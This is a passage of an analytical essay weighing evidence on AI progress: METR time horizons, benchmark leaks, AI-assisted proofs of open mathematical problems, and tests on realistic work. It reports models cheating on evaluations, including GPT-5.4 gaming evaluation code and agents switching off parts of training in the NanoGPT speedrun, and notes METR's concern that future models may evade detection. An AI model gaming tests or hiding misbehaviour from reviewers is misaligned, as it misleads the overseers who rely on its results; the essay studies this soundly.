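Marking every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. The score could still overstate it, though, because a cheating run that the reviewers miss counts as a pass. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It adds that the harness instructions and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

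Extrapolating the earlier trends from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February gives a horizon of roughly 20 to 36 hours by late June. Sol's horizon is below this range if cheating attempts count as failures, and well above it if they are excluded. The same runs could therefore be used to argue for either a slowdown or a sudden acceleration.

METR did conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means that Sol can't also be evidence for the trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

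An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a largely AI-generated news item by Smith. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of about 2.3, and Sol's by a factor of at least 24. Part of the gap between those factors must come from the shortage of long tasks, which makes each extra success raise the estimated horizon more, so the gap doesn't measure how much more Sol cheated.

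### What remains of the growth

For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the time horizon very little. A 10% fall is 0.15 of a doubling, or less than three weeks of growth at a doubling time of four months. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger, and because that model was the newest in the comparison, the effect also changes the apparent growth rate. The table shows how growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, depends on the horizon used for Opus 4.6, with the older model's horizon held at one hour.

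| Basis for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay at a 4-month doubling time | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | none | 3.2 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3 months | 4.0 months |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Hypothetical: it alone had memorised a third of all tasks | 4 h | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |

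The third row comes from Barry at METR, who removed the public tasks and applied his correction for noise. The last row tests close to the most extreme version of Witkin's suspicion. By the same reasoning as before, a model that had memorised a third of the tasks at every length would have a measured horizon three times its true one. If every model had memorised the same third, the whole line would be too high by about half a year's progress, but its slope would be right. The table assumes, less favourably, that the older model had memorised nothing. Even then, the horizon would have doubled faster than the old rate of once every seven months.

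So leaks could explain part of the recent acceleration, but not the overall growth. None of these corrections accounts for training on near-copies of test tasks, which would raise scores on private tasks too. Detecting that requires testing models on work that developers have had no reason to train for.

Cheating can't go into the table because we don't know whether it makes the chart overstate or understate growth. If reviewers miss some of the cheating and newer models cheat more, the chart overstates growth. If reviewers catch nearly all of it, the chart understates growth, because the standard rule counts those attempts as failures even on tasks that the newest models might have solved honestly. Closing each loophole and rerunning the model would settle the question for the attempts that METR detects. But a falling rate of detected cheating would not by itself show that models cheat less.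 METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection, and that testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

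## Problems with no known answer and puzzles never seen before

A correct proof of a previously unsolved problem can't come from a leaked answer, regardless of what the developer says about its training data, so it is stronger evidence than any comparison of old and new questions.

The problem does have to be unsolved, though. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, hadn't known about.

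The idea behind a solution may be in print even if the solution is not. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that a famously difficult problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Finding that change is real research, but it is weaker evidence of originality than inventing a new method. They also discuss a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and not failures, often without giving the cost or the amount of human help. The number of failures matters because solving ten problems out of twelve is much more impressive than solving ten out of a thousand.

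### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their benchmark to supply the missing number of attempts. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, taking only those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. An AI system has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and replays the whole proof, so the tricks that get past ordinary test suites mostly don't work. The agents had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers up to 2022.

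Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. (It also disproved a third, but at a cost of $405, so that one didn't count.)

The third was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two up to 2^(n−1) have this property. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

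Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, larger budgets and varying set-ups. These don't count as benchmark results, but they give a rare view of how consistently a model solves open problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
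| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at least once, but only two of them on every attempt. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. METR found a similar mix of consistent and inconsistent results on software tasks, but GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at nearly all of the problems here.

The samples are too small to measure reliability, even on the five. A model with a true success rate of 61% would still succeed in all six attempts about 5% of the time. A problem that the model could solve a third of the time would go unsolved in three attempts 30% of the time, so the model may have been able to solve a few of the 56.

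Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The increase is large for two months, but it isn't comparable with the benchmark scores because the outside solvers had no $300 limit or single-attempt rule.

### What stands behind the autumn's proofs

OpenAI had already announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The prize rules allow four versions of an answer, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of the two in which the flow breaks down. In its construction, a smooth outside force spins a fluid, initially at rest, into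 an ever thinner and faster vortex.

About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. People chose the problem and assigned separate groups of agents to try to prove it and to disprove it. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved other agents off the remaining Millennium problems, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes a cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer, calculates that the tokens for all the problems attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

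Rumours can still suggest where to look for a proof. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had in fact solved a related problem with an outside force. Buckmaster alleges in Scientific American that the rumours led OpenAI to concentrate on forcing, which most researchers had ignored. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

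The Lean proof verifies the theorem but not the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two use different arguments. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5. They claim only that a machine hasn't checked the paper, not that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

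Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the result but had learned very little from it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger version of the result. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Epoch AI counts some of the manuscripts as solutions to its Erdős problems, which provides outside confirmation for that part of the release. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems tried, and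 the total doesn't show how much staff steered the work.

Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean version matches the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the five "do not claim to fully understand".

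The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is also the best checked. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its average. Alpöge released the proof, written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland at MIT checked the proof himself and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Several independently written checking programs accepted the proof, so almost the only way it could still be wrong is if they share an unnoticed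 bug.

Mathematicians can accept a proof without fully understanding it, and nobody fully understands this one yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, hasn't decided whether to give it to Alpöge. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi, which should make it easier to study.

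Alpöge contributed more than anyone did in the Erdős benchmark, where the models worked alone. He spent about six weeks on the project and directed the search towards a promising approach. He says Claude then far outpaced him and used mathematics he hadn't mastered.

### How new are the ideas?

These results show that models can help produce new, correct mathematics, and in the Erdős run they did so without human guidance. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the models' best results, though they may raise scores on older tests. It is harder to judge how original the ideas are.

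OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is the clearest case of a solution built on ideas already in print, since it uses methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model mainly supplied the labour needed to finish it. The Riemann proof may be partly similar, since the breakthrough of 15 November combined several mathematical techniques, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). But that article also credits Claude with important ideas about how to combine them, and mathematicians had had many decades to try.

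A more recent OpenAI paper may go further and build new theory, but Zvi reports a dispute over which earlier work it should have cited. Such disputes are likely to continue until experts have worked through the proofs. Witten names the mass gap, the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, as a better test. He knows of no comparable groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is far off. If an AI proved it soon, that would be strong evidence against the view that models only finish what others have started.

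### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a less demanding kind of novelty, using two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. To finish a level, the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by taking actions and seeing what changes on the screen. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, so an agent that wastes many actions gets little credit for finishing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. Developers can still train on other games of the same type, so a high score shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but doesn't show that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

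People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000. The run used the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory handling.

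Memory matters because a game can take a long series of actions, and an agent that forgets an earlier experiment has to repeat it. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress older material instead of losing it. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

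Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% to the harness. That is correct, but the title overstates the harness's role, because Astra achieved most of the score without OpenAI's software. The 99.9% matters to customers who can use the same memory features, but it can't go on a trend line with the 0.50%, because that would count a change of harness as progress in the model.

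The rise to 62.7% is much harder to attribute to better memory handling. Even if better memory handling had tripled the best score in March, that score would have been only 1.5%. This is a rough check, because a harness can affect models differently, but the difference would have to be enormous to account for the other 61 points.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize's organisers disagree that their benchmark shows this. They point out in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The same move in the same position always has the same result, and an agent that makes a mistake loses only some points.

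### Why failure is so cheap in mathematics

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solved Erdős problem costs about $10,000, given a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt. That is modest for an important result, as they say, but only because Lean rejects the failed attempts at almost no cost. In most jobs, people have to check the work, so a 3% success rate would be useless.

Even within mathematics, checking proofs without Lean quickly becomes labour-intensive. The First Proof project tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Seven of the problems received at least one passing proof. Because the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, the organisers needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions, with two or three reading each.

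A theorem also needs to be proved only once, so after one group of agents had proved the Navier–Stokes result, it didn't matter how many others had failed. A payroll department, however, has to get the right answer every month, and 10,000 attempts don't help if nobody can tell which one is correct.

People also decided what would count as an answer to these mathematical problems before any model began. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Much other work is similar, including tasks that require judging what a client wants or whether a problem is worth solving. *Understanding AI* says that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proving more theorems won't settle whether models can handle such work, because each theorem comes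 with an exact statement of what has to be shown.

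## Tests on realistic work

Like the mathematics problems, METR's software tasks have an exact definition of success. METR's 2025 paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin uses them in his case against the chart. METR's tasks are scored automatically, mistakes do little harm, the model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone else, resources are rarely tight, and the environment mostly stays the same until the model acts on it. Understanding AI adds that a task at work is usually connected to other tasks and other people, who may change its goal halfway through or disagree about whether it succeeded.

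METR can't easily fix this by writing better tasks. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models, and that developers train heavily on such tasks. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability at all, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

### Messiness in METR's own tasks

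METR first checked how much realism mattered in its existing tasks. It listed 16 properties that tend to make real work harder than a test, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. It then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score equal to the number of these properties the task had. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

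Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But when METR split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, the models improved about as fast on both, and METR saw no plateau on the messier ones.

On a logistic curve with β = 1, a drop in success rate from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about 1.4 times as long, or half a doubling. With a doubling time of four months, each point of messiness therefore adds a delay of about two months.

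Extending this to a research paper is much more speculative. Even at 9 points, a paper is nearly 6 points messier than METR's average task. If each point keeps reducing the odds of success by the same factor, the delay is about 11 months. If each point keeps removing 8 percentage points, the success rate falls from 50% to about 3%, and the delay is about 20 months. METR had no tasks messy enough to show which assumption is right, or whether models improve as quickly on work that messy.

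The analysis also stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If later training on gradable exercises helped mostly with tidy tasks, results on the two groups of tasks may have diverged since then. Repeating the comparison with 2026 models would show whether they have.

### Newcomers and insiders

In its 2025 paper, METR also tested models on real issues from one of its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve these issues as the project's maintainers did. The models' results fit the main trend only when METR measured the issues' length by the contractors' times. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the pseudonymous critic tuesdaybornwhale concludes that METR is measuring the wrong thing, because most programmers know the code they work on. METR's choice of tasks that need little context makes the comparison fairer but the tasks less like a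 programmer's job.

A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a doubling time of four months. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an estimate that this factor and an 80% success requirement together push the forecast back by more than three years. One commenter calls this a misreading, arguing that the factor is so large because the maintainers applied months of accumulated knowledge to a job of perhaps ten minutes or an hour. On a project that takes an insider one month, a newcomer might need two months, or six in a very tricky field. The commenter therefore adds only about one doubling.

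If the reply is right, models' horizons on insiders' work should grow faster than METR's chart shows. Suppose a newcomer takes 18 times as long as an insider on a job that takes the insider an hour, and twice as long on one that takes the insider a month (167 working hours). To get from the first job to the second, a model's horizon has to rise 167-fold (7.4 doublings) measured by insiders' times, but only from 18 hours to 334 (4.2 doublings) measured by newcomers' times. At four months per doubling, getting from the first job to the second would take 17 months instead of 30.

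This assumes that a model can pick up the missing knowledge as a new employee does, which METR's tasks can't test. Kwa notes that none of them involves an exchange with a person over several turns, whereas most projects that take months require collaboration. He therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

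### Other kinds of work

METR's follow-up study of other fields found horizons for mathematics fairly similar to those for software. Kwa blames the much shorter horizons for visual computer use partly on poor perception. (He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.)

That 40- to 100-fold gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the time horizon for computer use doubles every four months, as it does for software, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. METR found doubling times of a few months in most of the fields in the follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Tesla's driving software was the exception, at about 0.6 doublings a year. A field that started 100 times behind and improved at that rate would need 11 years to reach the current software horizon.

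The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests a much wider mix of work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers who were paid to do them, and include video animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

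The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, another of the models tested, was between two and four hours, so a low score was expected on projects of this length, but not one this low. Much of the work was visual, an area where models were already far behind, and some agents delivered corrupt or incomplete files.

That result is from 2025 models. The score is also too close to zero to be a good baseline for measuring growth, as were the scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

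### When people judge the result

SWE-bench's tests are sometimes faulty, but even sound tests check only whether the code works. Software maintainers also care whether they can read it, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Their reasons were that the change didn't do its main job, broke other code, or was too low in quality.

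Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. METR included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this, so strict reviewing alone does not explain the figure of about half. The comparison is still unfair to the models in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human programmers can revise their changes after getting comments. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a few minutes of revision.

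Research is harder to judge, because a result can be technically correct and still not answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

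Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly, though they also know the problem best. Competent engineering alongside unacceptable research is what we would expect from Kwa's argument about gradable exercises, since a developer can easily train a model to make code run, but it is harder to train one to judge whether an experiment supports a conclusion.

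### Developers with and without AI

In all of these tests the AI works alone, but most programmers use it as a tool. METR ran a randomised trial to see how much it helped them, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public projects for years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

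The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the models are long out of date. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In July 2026, METR cited its own survey, in which people estimated that AI roughly doubled their productivity, and advised great caution about that estimate.

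METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its follow-up trial says that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that the trial's method has become unreliable, a problem the first trial mostly avoided. Among developers from the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

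The true effect was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, saving 25% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the second five, to avoid the risk of having to do the first five without AI, the trial will show no saving.

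Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer who supervises three jobs in parallel may finish more in a day but take longer on each one, which a trial that times single tasks would record as a slowdown.

Both problems were smaller when developers were willing to work without AI. Their later reluctance to do so is weak evidence that AI had become more useful, though the first trial shows that developers can be wrong about how much AI helps them.

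### Tasks that need judgement

Choosing a research direction is essential to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but it is hard to train for because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside AI companies complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software or searching for security holes. They are significantly weaker when the work requires strategic judgement or a good model of an opponent.

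METR has tried to test judgement directly. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update covers two tasks of this kind. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America. If such a task is graded against human ratings, a model loses points for disagreeing with the raters even when it has a good case, so some of the shortfall may not reflect poor judgement.

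The other task was to design new tests for AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing such tests is METR's speciality, so the judges knew what a useful one looks like. They considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, which seems to conflict with METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

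Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful design has to be well above it. On that reading, the models have improved noticeably within a year but still can't do the job, so "borderline above the bar" is not evidence that METR could hand this part of its work to a model.

Two verbal grades also can't be turned into a growth rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

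### How far the money goes

In July, METR (2026) proposed another measure that doesn't depend on the pass mark or the length of the task. It gives an agent and a person the same budget and compares how much each can improve something. Agents usually do better at small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but people overtake them at large ones. METR calls the budget at which the two do equally well the agent's "expenditure horizon".

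The first test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 successive records. The contest is still easy to score, but it is more realistic than most benchmarks in that skilled people had already found the obvious improvements.

METR needed a price for human progress. Two prolific contributors told its researchers, in effect, that a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. An agent's expenditure horizon is then the budget x at which

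agent's improvement in per cent = x / 2,500.

METR ran agents six times, starting from the contest's record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and that the highest horizon was $3,300. The human effort on the whole contest was worth an estimated $250,000.

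The agents were wasteful. They had continuous access to four clusters of expensive chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the result much. Under the formula, cutting Opus 4.8's costs to zero would raise its horizon to at most $3,750, which is what people would have spent to get the same 1.5% improvement. A higher horizon would require the agent to find more improvements.

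For the same reason, running the agent twice doesn't help. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They clear those branches quickly, which leaves little within reach of a second picker of the same height.

The speedrun's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of the better models' improvements. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 and described most of the rest as parameter adjustments. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

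At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. This is in the same range as the 50% horizons of leading models on METR's standard tasks at the time, such as 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard rule and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because the budget includes chips and the two measures define success differently. Still, it suggests that a model's horizon isn't necessarily far lower on a realistic problem if the results are easy to check.

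METR also warns that its estimate of the human cost could be far too high or too low. METR tested only agents working alone, and a person who knows when to use an agent may do better than a person or an agent working alone.

### Whether the gap is only a delay

Defenders of the forecasts can accept nearly all of these results and reply that scores on realistic work are rising too. If those scores are rising as fast as benchmark scores, the forecasts are wrong only in predicting AGI too early. Several of the realistic tests cover more than one generation of models, which allows a partial check of how fast scores are rising.

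In the maintainer study, newer models got more changes accepted, but METR estimates that the accepted share rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic score, a result it calls shaky. We should expect the accepted share to rise more slowly, in percentage points, even if maintainers keep rejecting the same half of the changes that pass. A rise in the automatic score from 40% to 60% would then raise the accepted share only from 20% to 30%. At that rejection rate, even a model that passed every test would have half its work rejected, so the gap can close only if maintainers accept a growing share of the changes that pass.

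The two developer trials suggest real improvement. The returning developers took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first trial, but 18% less time in the second. The ratio of time with AI to time without it therefore fell by 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82, in well under two years, and the selection problem means the true drop was probably larger. METR's horizons grew several-fold over the same period. This difference is consistent with Kwa's point that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

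On the speedrun, the models of August 2025 had an expenditure horizon of zero. Less than a year later, their successors had one of up to $3,300. This is clear progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* extends the comparison to later models, with 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest. In its best run, which lasted about three days, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap that the company uses as its scale. Its successor, Opus 5, closed 53.6% in a run of about the same length. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%, but its best run took 8.7 days. Prime Intellect doesn't estimate what it would cost to have people do the same work, so these results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, but they give no sign that progress stopped with the models METR tested.

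Every one of these measures has improved, which suggests that benchmark gains have some value outside the benchmark. None has enough results over time, on a suitable scale, to show whether performance on realistic work is keeping pace with METR's chart or falling further behind. OpenAI's records of its own research come closest, where estimated success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

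## Records of AI use inside companies

OpenAI's records cover work that its researchers needed done. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for January to July, and on 18 November it added figures up to October. Naam says outsiders had not had such detailed data from inside an AI company before the September release. The feedback loop towards AGI depends on automating AI research, so a weak result there would count against the forecasts more than a weak result on architecture or animation.

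### How OpenAI counts a success

These tasks are requests that members of OpenAI's research organisation made to a coding agent, rather than tasks designed as a test. The company also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. For the September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, the November report uses an updated method, so it would be a mistake to join the two sets of figures into one series.

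The headline results in the November report from OpenAI are for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This measurement is much less precise than METR's. The task lengths are estimated rather than timed from people doing the work. An AI judge may also miss faults that a person would find later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Dropping the uncertain outcomes probably biases the sample towards work with clear results, which critics also complain about in benchmarks.

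Records of AI use inside companies mostly avoid the problem of leaked answers, because a model can't have memorised the repair for a fault that appeared this morning. However, the model's output can still lead the AI judge to mark unfinished work as complete.

In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on most of a day's work without help, because the definition includes human direction.

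### Monitoring is easy, building is hard

The rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and its broader categories may include some of the narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
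| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from task length, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than writing the software that serves a model to its users. The order still fits poorly with the simplest version of the forecast, because writing code is near the bottom here even though it is what the benchmarks behind the forecast measure best.

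OpenAI's agents succeeded at building environments 29% of the time, which may be the most important number in the table. An environment is a set of practice tasks with a way to score them, which developers use to train models by trial and reward. To work out how to train systems for law or medicine, automated researchers will probably have to build a lot of environments.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

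Naam converts the companies' records into a time horizon at 80% success to compare them with METR's chart. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it shows a level but not a rate of growth.

Naam uses ECI scores to estimate METR's 80% horizon for the benchmark side of the comparison. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' real horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

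A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But part of that factor comes from METR's use of newcomers' times. If newcomers' times account for the full factor of ten that Naam allows, and OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, the remaining factor is 3.3, a delay of seven months.

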